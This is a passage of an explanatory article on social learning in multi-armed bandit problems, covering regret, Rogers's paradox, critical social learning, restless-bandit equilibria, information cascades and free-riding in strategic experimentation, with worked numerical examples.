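# Learning from Others in Bandit Problems: When Copying Helps Individuals, When It Hurts, and How the Gain Is Measured

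## Bandit problems and what counts as a gain from watching others

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options whose payoffs the chooser can discover only by trying them. Social learning in a bandit problem means learning from other choosers' actions, earnings or both, in addition to one's own trials. Biologists, psychologists, economists and computer scientists study it because the situation is common. Animals choose among feeding grounds, farmers among crops and diners among restaurants, and most of them can see what their neighbours are doing. It is not obvious that watching makes them better off, because someone who copies saves the effort of searching but may copy a mistake, and a group in which everyone copies finds nothing new.

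### The problem a lone learner faces

The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes a gambler facing several machines that look identical but pay differently. The basic version has K options, or "arms", and T rounds. In each round the gambler pulls one arm and collects a random reward from a distribution specific to that arm, but doesn't learn what the other arms would have paid. Slivkins traces the field to a 1933 paper by Thompson and the design of medical trials, while *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) credits Herbert Robbins, who formulated the problem as one of designing experiments in sequence.

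A gambler has 100 free pulls on three machines, each of which pays either one coin or nothing. Machine A pays on 30% of pulls, B on 50% and C on 60%, but the gambler does not know these rates. One pull of each machine might yield a coin from A and nothing from B or C. If the gambler then stays with A, they will take home about 30 coins, where C would have paid about 60. Playing the machine that looks best so far is *exploitation*, and trying a machine in order to learn about it is *exploration*. The two conflict because a pull used to learn about B cannot also be used on the machine that currently looks best.

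A more careful gambler might try each machine ten times and then settle on whichever paid most often. Those 30 trial pulls would earn about four fewer coins than 30 pulls on C, with three lost on A and one on B. In about one run in four, B will have paid more often than C over the ten pulls, and staying with B for the remaining 70 pulls loses another seven coins. A longer trial period would make that mistake rarer but lose more coins on A and B during the trial.

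*Regret* adds up losses of this kind:

R(T) = μ\* × T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

Here μ\* is the average payoff of the best arm and μ(a_t) that of the arm the learner chose in round t. Slivkins proves that a gambler who tries everything first, with a trial period of the right length, has an expected regret that grows no faster than T^(2/3) × (K log T)^(1/3). This bound grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. When payoffs never change, then, a competent gambler learning alone eventually finds the best arm, and watching others mostly makes the search shorter and cheaper. Five gamblers who each run the ten-pull trial on the same three machines lose about 20 coins between them. If they pooled what they saw, six pulls each would give them all the information from one full trial, for a total loss of four coins. But each gambler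 would rather let the other four do the trying, which is called *free-riding*.

The machines so far have been *stationary*, meaning their odds stay the same. In a *restless* bandit, the payoffs change over time, by slow drift or sudden jumps. *Interactive Restless Multi-armed Bandit Game and Swarm Intelligence Effect* (Yoshida, Hisakado and Mori, 2015) describes a game with 100 arms, each of which has a fixed chance of receiving a new random payoff in every round. If that chance is 10%, the probability that an arm still pays what it paid when the learner last looked falls below one half after seven rounds. At 20%, this takes four rounds. Learners can never finish exploring, and what they learn from others also goes out of date. In this game, information from others arrives one round older than what learners find out for themselves.

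### What one learner can see of another

A learner who sees others' *choices* but not their rewards might notice that a neighbour keeps pulling arm C. This is a useful hint, because people drift towards arms that have rewarded them well, and a settled habit reflects many trials that the learner never saw. But it doesn't show how large C's rewards are, and a single pull may be an experiment rather than a preference. Wu and Toyokawa (2025) use this setting as the simplest social version of the task in *Tutorial 1*, teaching material for a summer school on social learning. They then add a rule that everyone who picks the same arm must split the reward, which gives players a reason to be wary of popular arms.

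A watcher who sees only *payoffs* learns how much there is to win but not which arm to pull. Seeing *both choices and payoffs* is worth nearly as much as pulling an arm oneself, provided the arms pay both learners alike. In *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, a review of the brain research, Morishita and Suzuki (2026) treat learning from others' actions and learning from others' rewards as separate processes, which scanning studies link to different parts of the prefrontal cortex.

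*When to stop social learning from a predecessor in an information-foraging task* (Suganuma, Naito and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of seeing a demonstrator's payoffs, choices or both. The 185 students each had 100 trials on a 30-armed bandit. For the first 15 trials they watched the demonstrator, a computer program with a 15-trial head start, and could then either keep watching (up to trial 60) or start choosing. On a scale from 1 (only the worst arms) to 6 (always the best one), the students' own later choices averaged 3.96 if they had seen only payoffs, 4.26 if they had seen only choices and 4.48 if they had seen both. Seeing both was statistically significantly better than seeing only payoffs but not than seeing only choices, so most of the useful information seems to have come from the choices.

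Fuller information also had a drawback. Students who had seen both explored less once on their own, and over the last 40 trials they chose the single best arm less often than the demonstrator did, whereas students who had seen only choices matched the demonstrator. All three groups had a demonstrator to watch, so these scores compare kinds of information but do not measure the gain from watching over playing alone.

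Ratings are an imperfect substitute for observed payoffs because people can give false ones. Toyokawa, Kim and Kameda (2014), in *Human Collective Intelligence under Dual Exploration-Exploitation Dilemmas*, put people in groups of five on a 30-armed bandit. Half of the groups saw how many members had chosen each arm in the previous round. The other half also saw the members' average rating of each arm on a five-point scale. Members could give a false rating without lowering their own payoff, but to fake a choice they had to pull a bad arm and take the loss. Of the 70 people who could rate, 20 gave ratings that were not reliably and positively related to the payoffs they had received, and three of those rated bad arms as good or good arms as bad. Honest raters also made the averages less reliable, because one person's usual score was a 3 and another's a 5. The number of people choosing an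 arm correlated with its true quality at 0.45, and the ratings only at 0.22.

In the last 20 rounds, the groups with ratings chose worse arms, with an average quality of 4.49 against 5.10 for the other groups on the same six-point scale. That difference was barely significant, and the two kinds of group did not differ significantly over the whole game. The evidence that ratings are less reliable than choices is fairly solid, but the evidence that they do harm is weaker.

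### Rules for when and whom to copy

A *social learning strategy* is a rule for copying selectively, which makes sense because a neighbour may be wrong, out of date or merely copying someone else. The biologist Kevin Laland drew up the best-known list in 2004, with three rules about when to copy and nine about whom to copy. They include copying kin, friends or elders, copying whatever is rare, and copying when one's own returns are disappointing. Three of the rules appear far more often than the rest in research on bandits.

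Under *copy when uncertain*, whether individuals copy others depends on how much they know themselves. For example, a gambler who has just sat down copies the neighbours but ignores them after pulling every lever fifty times.

*Copy the majority* requires only a count of choices. In the list, it means *conformity*, or playing the most common choice more often than its share among neighbours. If seven neighbours out of ten play C, a learner who copies one of the ten at random plays C 70% of the time, while a learner who conforms plays it more often. Conformity works well if the seven found C independently and badly if six of them copied the seventh.

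*Copy the successful* requires some sign of how well others are doing, either their payoffs or an outward mark such as health or wealth. In a noisy bandit, it can lead a learner to copy someone who was merely lucky, such as a neighbour who won twice on machine A.

When Laland wrote, most of the evidence that animals follow such rules came from studies with other aims. Experiments on people have since added a good deal more. Morishita and Suzuki report that people give others' behaviour more weight when they are less confident in their own judgement, although some stick to their own estimate however unsure they are. They also report that people tend to follow the majority and those who are successful.

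Rules for copying others are more flexible than a list of them suggests. Kendal, Boogert and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Social Learning Strategies*, a review covering humans and other animals, that one individual may use several strategies at once and that individuals' strategies need not match the pattern visible in the population. A group's convergence on one arm therefore does not prove that its members are conformists. In *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025) ran six experiments with 1,941 people and found that participants adjusted their copying according to the rewards it had brought them. On that account, people learn whom to copy much as they learn which arm to pull.

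### Better off than whom?

"Learning together works" can mean that each individual earns more than they would have earned alone, that the group's average goes up, or that the group outdoes its best member. People easily confuse these claims, but one can be true while another is false.

In the earlier example with three machines and five gamblers, four gamblers would settle on B and one would find C if each played alone. If they can watch each other, the four see the fifth playing C and switch. The four gain and the average rises, but the gambler who found C gains nothing, and nobody does better than that gambler.

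Gains were also uneven in the real groups that Toyokawa and colleagues studied. Members who explored more earned less than the members who followed them, even though the groups on average did better than people working alone. We can't tell from the average whether the explorers would have done better by themselves. *Optimal Learning Dynamics of Multi Agents in Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* (Nakayama, Nakamura and Hisakado, 2020) analyses the individual and the group separately. One solution of its model is a Nash equilibrium, a mix of copying and searching that no agent can improve on by changing its behaviour alone. The other is a Pareto optimum, a mix from which no agent can gain without another losing. The two need not coincide.

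Outdoing the best member is also a separate matter. In the experiment by Suganuma and colleagues, students who watched all of the demonstrator's actions did not outperform it afterwards, but they may still have done much better than they would have with no demonstrator to watch.

An individual's own performance is what matters when they decide whether to watch others. The *gain from social information* here means an individual's performance with access to others' behaviour minus the same individual's performance without it. Some authors call a positive gain a *swarm intelligence effect*.

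### The missing comparison

The gain for person i is G_i = Y_i(with) − Y_i(without), where Y is the person's score with or without others to watch. Nobody can observe both terms at once. A person who plays the three machines alone and then again with others already knows in the second game that C is best. Using three new machines for the second game would remove that knowledge, but the player would still have had practice, and the new machines might be easier or the player luckier.

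Comparing a copied arm with the best arm the copier had already found is a poor way to measure the gain from copying, because the copier might have found a better arm later if it had kept looking. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) tested populations of ten language-model agents on a 25-armed bandit. With one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the copied arm was better than the best arm the copier had found for itself in 93.2% of the comparable cases. Yet populations of that model earned about a fifth less over 100 rounds when the agents could watch each other than when they could not. Agents that could see a peer's good arm crowded onto it and stopped trying the others.

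Jha and colleagues could make this comparison because software can be restarted with no memory of earlier runs. They ran the same models on the same eight sets of arms with and without observation. They also compared the two conditions at equal computation, because watching uses computation that could have gone to searching, and a gain from extra computation should not be counted as a gain from the information. People remember earlier runs, so studies of people have to use a substitute for the score the same person would have earned in the other condition.

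A control group, such as the people whom Toyokawa and colleagues had play alone, provides the scores of similar people who could not watch others, so it gives an average gain but does not show who gained. A solitary benchmark instead uses the calculated score of a very good learner who knows the task's statistics but cannot observe others. Real people working alone would score below this benchmark, so any gain Yoshida and colleagues found above it is a minimum. Researchers can also fit a model to a person's choices to estimate how that person learns, then simulate the same learner without neighbours, though the result is only as reliable as the model.

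## Models of populations that mix copying and searching

With a mathematical model, researchers can calculate the comparison that studies of people lack. The most influential calculation of this kind is in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, where the anthropologist Alan Rogers (1988) invented a species, the "snerdwump", to show that natural selection can produce the capacity to learn from others without leaving individuals better off on average. Many scholars had assumed otherwise.

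### A species that gains nothing from copying

In Rogers's model, snerdwumps are either searchers or copiers. A searcher tries things out until it finds the behaviour that suits the current environment, and this effort reduces its payoff. A copier adopts the behaviour of a randomly chosen member of the previous generation. Rogers compares searchers to a rat that samples unfamiliar food and sometimes poisons itself, and copiers to a rat that eats only what an elder eats. Offspring inherit their parent's way of learning, and whichever kind has the higher payoff leaves more offspring. The environment changes from time to time, and behaviour learned before a change then gives no benefit on average.

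Suppose the right behaviour gives a payoff of 1 and outdated behaviour gives 0, searching reduces the payoff by 0.2, copying does not reduce it, and the environment changes with probability 0.1 per generation. A searcher's payoff is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, whatever the others do.

A copier's earnings depend on how many others are copying. Let q be the fraction of copiers in the population and x the chance that a copier's behaviour is right. With probability 1 − q the copier has picked a searcher, who was certainly right. With probability q it has picked another copier, who was right with probability x. Either way, the behaviour is still right only if the environment has not changed since, which has a probability of 0.9. Therefore

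x = 0.9 × [(1 − q) + q × x], which gives x = 0.9(1 − q) / (1 − 0.9q).

Since copying is free, x is also what a copier earns. The first copier in a population of searchers earns 0.9, more than a searcher's 0.8, so copying spreads. When 80% of the population copies, a copier earns only 0.64. If everybody copied, they would earn nothing, because nobody would have looked at the environment for generations. Copiers and searchers earn the same when q = 5/9. Copiers increase below that share and decrease above it, so the population settles there and everyone earns 0.8. They would have earned the same without copying, so the gain from social information is zero.

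At this equilibrium eight snerdwumps in nine behave correctly, whereas all would in a population made up only of searchers. Copiers lose exactly as much from their mistakes as they save by not searching. A population in which only a third copied would average 0.82, but copying would spread, because a searcher's offspring that switched to copying would earn 0.86 instead of 0.8.

Rogers's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact formula. If copiers earn more than searchers when copiers are rare and less when they are common, the curve of their earnings must cross the searchers' level somewhere, and at that point everyone earns what searchers earn. Biologists already knew that selection doesn't always raise average success when a type does worse as it becomes more common. The result became known as Rogers's paradox because it clashes with the impression that culture has served humans extremely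 well.

This result depends on a changing environment. *Model 18*, a simulation in Alex Mesoudi's online course on modelling cultural evolution, has 10,000 agents, a 10% chance of environmental change per generation and searchers who find the right behaviour only half the time. Copiers came to make up about 80% of the population, and average success stayed close to that of searchers and was often lower. When Mesoudi switched off environmental change, copiers took over almost completely and did clearly better than searchers. But if the snerdwumps' environment changed too often, copying would never spread. With a 0.3 probability of change, even the first copier would earn only 0.7.

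### Copying that makes searching better

Rogers noted that his model did not allow individuals to copy successful individuals more often than others, improve on what they had copied, or choose between copying and searching according to how good the available information was. Most later replies added one of these abilities.

The cultural evolution theorists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in 1995 that Rogers's result is to be expected if copying only saves the effort of searching. They then analysed two models in which copying also makes individual learning easier or more accurate. Copying can raise average success in these models, according to the summary in Nakayama, Hisakado and Mori's *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* (2017).

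The extra condition matters because selection brings copiers' earnings to the searchers' level, so the average can rise only if searchers earn more. Suppose that a snerdwump's glance at what others are doing rules out some of the options and cuts the cost of a search from 0.2 to 0.15. Searchers then earn 0.85, and the share of copiers settles at about 37%, where copiers also earn 0.85.

The arithmetic is correct, but whether watching others makes searching easier or better in a given task is an empirical question. It plausibly does in a bandit, where a gambler who sees that all the regulars avoid machine A can use the trial pulls on B and C. This is much less plausible when a learner can only adopt or reject a finished answer.

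### Copy, check, and search if the copy fails

*Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) keeps Rogers's set-up but drops the assumption that each individual always copies or always searches. Its critical social learner copies first, checks whether the copied behaviour works, and searches only if it does not.

With the snerdwumps' numbers and a free check, all members of a population of critical learners end each generation with the right behaviour. A copy therefore fails only when the environment has just changed, which happens one time in ten. Each critical learner loses 0.2 by searching in one generation out of ten, so it earns 0.98 on average. A pure copier among them would earn 0.9 and a pure searcher 0.8, so neither can spread. Enquist and colleagues conclude that critical learning always beats pure copying and usually beats pure searching. It is evolutionarily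 stable (once it is common, no rival strategy can displace it) unless copying is very error-prone, the environment is very changeable, or copying itself lowers the payoff much more than searching does.

The assumption that checking doesn't reduce payoffs is generous. If checking reduces a learner's payoff by 0.1, each member of a population made up only of critical learners earns 0.88, while a copier who joins them and skips the check earns 0.9. Unchecked copying then spreads to about 22% of the population, where everyone earns 0.875. The gain shrinks as the reduction grows, and at 0.16 the population is back at 0.8, so the reply holds only when checking reduces payoffs by less than that.

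The effort needed to check a copied behaviour depends on the task. In these models, a learner can tell that a behaviour is wrong without knowing which one is right. That is reasonable for a rat with a stomach ache, but much less so for a gambler who copies a neighbour onto machine B, which pays half the time, when machine C would pay 60% of the time. The gambler can't learn from several wins on B whether C is better, and finding out takes the long run of pulls that copying was supposed to avoid.

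### When everyone copies their neighbours

Snerdwumps copy anyone in the population, and their offspring can appear anywhere. *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved* (Rendell, Fogarty and Laland, 2009) simulated 6,400 individuals on a square grid. Individuals could learn either from the whole population or only from their eight neighbours, and offspring replaced either anyone on the grid or one of the parent's neighbours.

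When copying and reproduction both ranged over the whole grid, the simulation came close to Rogers's result. When both were local and searching carried a fairly large penalty, copiers took over almost the whole population, and its average success fell below that of a population of searchers. In a version where survival depended on success, the population shrank, and in some runs it died out.

The cause lay at the borders between copiers and searchers. A copier next to a searcher gets fresh information without searching and does better than that searcher, so the border moves into the searchers' territory. Copiers far behind the border have only each other to copy, so their information grows stale, but they aren't competing with any searchers. If a mutation produces a searcher among them, its neighbours copy what it finds and outbreed it. Local copying alone did not have this effect; offspring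 also had to stay near their parents. Selection can therefore spread a habit that leaves everyone worse off, rather than merely cancelling the gain from social information.

However, blind copying among neighbours raised average success above the searchers' level when the environment had only ten possible states and the search cost was above about 0.5. Rendell and colleagues traced this to young individuals starting with their parent's behaviour. Successful parents had more offspring, so good behaviour was over-represented among those available to copy. When the simulated young started with random behaviour instead, the advantage vanished. Inheriting behaviour therefore adds back the first item on Rogers's list of omissions, that successful individuals have more imitators.

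Critical learners, who copied first and searched only if copying failed, raised average success under the conditions that Enquist and colleagues had predicted, whether learning was local or not. Individuals who searched first and copied only if searching failed also raised it. Copying first did better when the penalty for searching was about ten times the penalty for copying. Searching first did better when the environment differed from place to place, because what worked for a neighbour then often failed in the copier's own location.

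### A restless bandit with self-interested agents

Self-interest, like natural selection, might eliminate the gain from copying. Nakayama, Hisakado and Mori study this question with a restless bandit taken from a 2010 tournament of computer strategies. It has one good arm and infinitely many bad ones, and N agents take turns in random order. An agent who knows the good arm plays it and earns 1. Any other agent copies with probability r or searches at random with probability 1 − r. Searching succeeds with probability s. Copying succeeds with probability c if at least one agent knows the good arm, and otherwise fails. After each turn, with probability e/N, the good arm turns bad, another arm becomes good, and all agents lose their knowledge. An agent's score is the long-run share of time that it knows the good arm.

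Copying is no cheaper than searching here. Its only advantage is a higher chance of success, and the authors therefore concentrate on cases where c is larger than s. An agent who only ever searches scores

s / (a + s), where a = e / (1 − e/N),

whatever the others do. If M of the agents always search and the rest always copy, a copier scores

[M × s / (a + M × s)] × [c / (a + c)].

The first factor is the share of the time that at least one agent knows the good arm, and the second is the chance that the copier has caught up. With ten agents, s = 0.3, c = 0.8 and e = 0.2, a searcher scores 0.595. A copier scores 0.74 when the other nine agents search but only 0.47 when only one does. With two searchers and eight copiers, searchers and copiers score almost exactly the same, so Rogers's paradox returns when habits are fixed.

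The result changes when each agent can choose its own r. Nakayama and colleagues prove that there is then exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which all agents copy at the same rate. In the example, that rate is 0.71 and everyone scores 0.637, compared with 0.595 for a lone searcher. The equilibrium is also evolutionarily stable, so agents with a different copying rate cannot spread. Nakayama and colleagues regard the paradox as solved in the sense that social information raises scores and no agent gains by changing its copying rate.

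Mixing copying and searching works better than doing only one, because the two fail at different times. As long as anybody knows the good arm, copying works 80% of the time. When nobody does, copying never works, and an agent who only copies has to wait for someone else to find the good arm, while an agent who mixes will soon search for itself. This is critical social learning spread over several turns, and it also assumes that agents can always tell whether their arm is the good one.

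The gain exists only if N × (c − s) > a + c, which is harder for small groups to satisfy because fewer other members are searching. In a group of ten, copying has to succeed only slightly more often than searching, about 36% of the time against 30%. In a pair with the same s and e, copying would have to succeed more than 82% of the time, so at c = 0.8 neither member would copy.

The equilibrium is also not the best the group could do. If the ten agents agreed to copy at a rate of 0.48, each would score 0.666. Free-riding, which also occurs in economists' models of repeated experimentation, prevents this. At equilibrium, the agents get about three-fifths of the possible gain.

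Copying in this model never passes on a wrong answer, which Nakayama and colleagues said in their 2020 paper was a deliberate choice. They also considered a variant in which the chance of copying successfully is proportional to the share of agents who know the good arm. They could not solve the variant exactly, but in simulations it behaved much like the original model with a lower c. Copying wrong answers would therefore shrink the gain and, in small groups, could remove it.

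### How a group can copy too much

In the ten-agent example, the gain from copying disappears when everyone copies at a rate of 0.80, and above that rate each agent does worse than a lone searcher. Self-interested agents stop at 0.71, but agents who copy out of habit or by design might copy more.

Mori, Nakayama and Hisakado (2016), in *Phase transition of social learning collectives and "Echo chamber"*, studied that case in an earlier version of the model. All agents copy at the same fixed rate r, and there may be several good arms. For a very large group the average score is

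[r × c + (1 − r) × s] / [e + r × c + (1 − r) × s],

which rises with r all the way. In a finite group it does not. The table applies their exact formula for a single good arm, with s = 0.1, c = 1 and e = 0.3, and gives the average share of agents who know the good arm.

| Copying rate | 10 agents | 100 agents | Unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 58% | 61% |
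| 0.7 | 36% | 65% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 58% | 75% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 19% | 77% |

In a group of 100 agents, a moderate amount of copying more than doubles the score, but a copying rate of 0.99 leaves the agents worse off than if they had never copied. At that rate, for three-quarters of the time, no agent knows the good arm. When the good arm changes, agents almost always try to find the new one by copying others who don't know it either. In smaller groups, copying becomes harmful at lower rates because the agents make fewer searches in total.

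Having several good arms protects a group only if its members spread out over them. Copying reduces this spread, because an arm that already has many players attracts more. Mori and colleagues call it an "echo chamber" when the average score falls below 90% of the value predicted by the formula for very large groups. In their simulations of groups of 10 to 50 agents, groups in this state knew fewer than one good arm on average. A larger group can avoid it, but the size needed grows very quickly with the copying rate r. The logarithm of that size is proportional to r × c / ((1 − r) × s), so if c and s stay the same, the logarithm is nine times as large at a copying rate of 0.9 as at 0.5.

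The "phase transition" in the paper's title is a threshold for fluctuations in large groups with many good arms, and it is separate from the point at which copying starts to hurt. It lies at r = s / (s + c), or about 9% copying with the values in the table. Below it, the number of agents who know a good arm varies about as much as if they had found their arms independently. Above it, the swings grow out of proportion to the group's size, because many agents use the same arm and lose it together. The average keeps rising well beyond this threshold, so a group copying at a moderate rate may do better on average than lone searchers and still suffer occasional collapses that lone searchers, spread over many arms, would not.

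### From equilibrium to behaviour

All these results concern rules that the modeller chose. They show that a gain from copying can survive natural selection or self-interest if individuals switch between copying and searching and can recognise a bad copy with little effort. Rogers pointed out that a counterexample to a general claim doesn't have to be realistic, so his imaginary species was enough to refute the belief that learning from others must be beneficial. But his predictions about which human habits track the environment depend on the model resembling human life, and he advised readers to treat them with some scepticism.

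The equilibrium copying rate is calculated from s, c, e and N, which a real learner would not know. In the 2020 paper, Nakayama and colleagues asked whether agents could reach it by trial and error. They proved that agents who keep adjusting their copying rate towards the best reply to the others' current rates always reach the equilibrium. Because this requires each agent to know how often the others copy, the researchers also simulated agents who change their own rate slightly and watch what happens to their earnings. These agents seemed to reach the same equilibrium.

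Such an agent has to average its earnings over many choices to notice the effect of a small change, but a person in a laboratory makes only a few hundred. The 2017 paper concedes that the steady-state assumption may be unrealistic for experiments. It suggests putting one person among computer agents that copy at the equilibrium rate and seeing whether the person does the same. Even a match would not reveal the person's rule, because someone could copy 71% of the time by copying when uncertain, by copying out of habit or by working out the best reply.

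## Theorems on groups that learn from a shared record

The agents in Rogers's model and its successors copy without weighing the evidence behind what they copy. A more careful agent would treat every earlier choice as a clue and combine it with its own information. Economists proved in 1992 that groups of such agents can still settle on the wrong option.

### Information cascades

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a queue of people who each decide once whether to adopt something new, which is equally likely to be worth adopting or not. Each person has a private hint that is right with probability p > 1/2 and sees what everybody ahead decided. Nobody sees the others' hints or how their decisions turned out.

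Suppose the hints are right 70% of the time. Ann goes first and follows her hint. If she adopts, Bob knows that her hint was favourable. He adopts if his own is favourable too, and tosses a coin if it is not, because the two hints cancel out. Suppose Carol then sees two adoptions. Ann's hint was favourable and Bob's probably was. Together these outweigh one unfavourable hint, so Carol adopts whatever her own hint is. Dan therefore learns nothing about Carol's hint from her choice. He is in the same position as she was and also adopts, as does everyone after him. If only one of Ann and Bob had adopted, their hints would have cancelled out and Carol would have had only her own to go on.

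An *information cascade* has begun once a person's best choice is the same whatever their own hint. At 70% accuracy, one is under way after two people in 79% of queues, and after ten people in all but about one queue in 2,400. The probability that the cascade is the right one is

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)],

which comes to 75%. Someone who ignored the queue would be right 70% of the time, while someone who could see all the hints in a long queue would almost always be right. Watching therefore still helps people late in the queue, but they gain 5 percentage points out of a possible 30. In a survey of the field, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, calculate that this share stays below one half however accurate the hints are.

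Better information at the front of the queue can make the outcome worse. If Ann's hint is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, Bob copies her even when his own hint disagrees, and so does everyone behind him. They are then all right 71% of the time instead of 75%. Overconfidence can improve the outcome. If Bob trusts his own hint slightly too much, he never tosses the coin, so his choice always reveals his hint. If the others know this, people late in the queue are right 81% of the time.

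Cascades are also fragile, because each one is based on only slightly more evidence than a single person holds. One new public hint can end a cascade that hundreds of people have joined. In an example from the survey, there is a 10% chance that the right answer is redrawn at random after the hundredth person. The right answer changes 5% of the time, but the crowd changes its behaviour more than 9% of the time.

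This failure depends on choices being coarse. If people decided how much to invest, rather than whether to adopt, small differences in the amounts would reveal their hints. A gambler choosing between levers cannot show doubt this way. Finer choices do not always help, though. In Abhijit Banerjee's 1992 model, people can pick any point on a line, but only the exact right point earns a reward, so copying someone who may have found it is better than choosing a point nearby.

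### When everyone can see every payoff

Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) prove in *Bandit Social Learning* that a group can fail even when it has a public record of payoffs. This happens for a different reason than a cascade, which forms because the hints stay private.

The model resembles a website with product reviews. Each of two arms gives a reward of 1 with a fixed, unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The record starts with N₀ trials of each arm. Agents arrive one at a time, read the whole record, choose an arm once and add the result to the record. A *greedy* agent chooses the arm with the higher average reward in the record.

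Suppose that a good option pays with probability 0.6 and a worse one with probability 0.5, and that the record starts with two trials of each. The good option fails both times with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The worse option succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Both happen with probability 0.12. The good option's average is then zero, and the other's stays above zero however often it fails later, so greedy agents never try the good option again. In such a run, a thousand agents get about 100 fewer successes than if they had all chosen the good option. The probability that greedy agents get stuck on the worse option is at least 0.12, because the good option can also fall behind after a third or fourth trial.

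A longer starting record makes it very unlikely that the good option fails every time. With 20 trials of each option, this happens in about one case in 90 million. But the good option can be abandoned without failing every time, and the main theorem gives a far larger probability for this. If the two options are close in quality, the probability that no greedy agent ever chooses the good one is at least of order 1/√N₀, so making the starting record four times as long only halves the bound.

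The proof combines two independent unlucky events. The good arm's starting average is low, and the worse arm's average never drops below a level slightly above that. Because an average moves less as trials accumulate, the worse arm's average has a fixed chance of never falling below a level just under its true rate, even with an endless stream of agents.

The theorem also covers agents who are not simply greedy. An agent may give an arm any score within √(η/n) of its average, where n is the number of trials on record and η measures how far the agent is willing to depart from the average. The probability that no agent ever chooses the good arm is then at least

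C × √((1 + η)/N₀) × e^(−C′ × (η + N₀Δ²)).

Δ is the difference between the arms' true rates. The theorem requires both rates to lie between c and 1 − c for some positive c, and N₀ to be at least 64η/c² + 1/c. The constants C and C′ depend on c. The two-trial example falls just short of the minimum N₀, but a companion theorem covers shorter records. Because the theorem doesn't specify the constants, it shows how the risk changes with the record but can't be used to calculate the risk in a particular case.

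If the probability of failure is positive, the group's expected regret grows in proportion to the number of agents. If a good algorithm made all the choices, regret would grow at most logarithmically with that number.

Optimism reduces the risk, but pessimism is no better than greed. Suppose every agent adds the full √(η/n) to each average, with η = 1. After two failures the good option scores 0.71. The worse one scores about 0.5 + 1/√n, which drops below 0.71 after 24 trials, and the next agent goes back to the good option. Five straight failures (a 1% chance) would lower the good option's score to 0.45, and agents might then abandon it for good. A fixed amount of optimism therefore makes this outcome rarer but doesn't rule it out. To stop regret from growing in proportion to the number of agents, η has to rise with the logarithm of that number. Not everyone needs to be optimistic, because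 a small fraction of optimists will keep adding to the good option's record for the rest.

Each greedy agent does the best it can for itself, and on average a single decision-maker cannot lose by having more data. The group fails because no agent gains from a trial that only later agents would use. Banihashem and colleagues point to two situations in which other researchers have proved that greedy choice works well. In one, the agents' circumstances differ enough that every arm gets chosen by some agents for their own reasons. In the other, so many arms are nearly optimal that missing the best one hardly matters.

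### Agents who make several decisions

An agent who acts more than once has some reason to explore. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026), each agent makes m decisions in a row before leaving. This is sometimes enough for the group to find the best arm. For example, suppose there are two arms with fixed payoffs, m = 2, and each agent cares only about the better of its two results. The first agent then tries both arms, and everyone afterwards knows which is better.

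With random payoffs, letting each agent make m decisions does not ensure that the group explores enough, however large m is. Agents in the model start from the same beliefs, read the whole record and plan their own m decisions perfectly. Each trial has a small cost, and an agent can skip a turn. An agent may care about the sum of its results, the best, the worst, or any other measure that ignores the order of the results and never falls when one of them improves. In all these cases, the paper proves that, with positive probability, the agents together try the better arm only a few times, and that regret grows in proportion to the number of agents.

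An agent has no reason to try an arm if even successes on every turn before its last decision could not raise the arm's estimated success rate above its rival's. Suppose the agents at first consider every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely, and the rival's estimated rate stays near one half. Two early failures are enough to rule an arm out for an agent with two decisions, because one success would raise its estimate only to 2/5. For an agent with five decisions, five failures are enough, because four successes would raise the estimate only to 5/11. An arm that succeeds 60% of the time starts with two failures in 16% of cases and with five in about 1%.

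Longer episodes therefore make failure rarer in this example, and the proven lower bound on its probability shrinks exponentially with m. It is not known how fast the true probability shrinks. The result also depends on agents being allowed to skip turns. If they had to use every turn and cared only about their best result, an agent that succeeded immediately could explore at random in its remaining turns without losing anything.

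### Waiting for others to try

Agents who stay and watch each other have another reason not to explore, since someone else might do it. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extends the two-armed bandit to many players who face the same problem and learn from each other's trials. Information is then a public good that benefits every player, whoever ran the trial, so players are tempted to free-ride.

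A small example shows how much free-riding can reduce the gain from social information. Two players choose between two options in each of two rounds. The safe option gives 1 per round. The risky one gives either 2 in every round or 0 in every round, with a 40% chance that it gives 2. One trial by either player shows both which kind it is. A player alone who tries the risky option expects 0.8 in the first round and 1.4 in the second, for a total of 2.2, compared with 2 from playing safe. A player who plays safe in the first round while the other tries the risky option expects 1 + 1.4 = 2.4, so each would rather the other went first. If they cannot agree on who does, in equilibrium each tries it with probability one half, and both expect 2.2. The gain from social information is then zero, as it was for the snerdwumps, and in a quarter of games nobody tries the risky option.

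If the chance of the good kind is only 30%, neither player tries the risky arm. A player who did would expect 1.9, less than the 2 from playing safe. But the other player would expect 2.3, so the pair would be better off with one trial than with none.

Bolton and Harris also identified an *encouragement effect* that works against free-riding. When results are noisy, one trial is not conclusive. If a player's trial goes well, the others become more hopeful and try the risky option too, and the first player learns from their results. This prospect can lead a player to keep trying the risky option at odds that would make a lone player give up.

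The encouragement effect requires that a trial now makes others more likely to try later, and that their trials are still useful to the first player. It disappears in a version where a single success proves that the risky option is good, because after a success there is nothing left to learn, and after a failure the others are less hopeful. In the symmetric equilibrium of that game, the total amount of trying does not depend on the number of players, so a larger group learns no more than one person would. Even with encouragement, free-riding keeps the group from reaching its best result as long as players respond only to the current odds. Players who also respond to how the others behaved in the past can do better.

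### Learners who keep exploring

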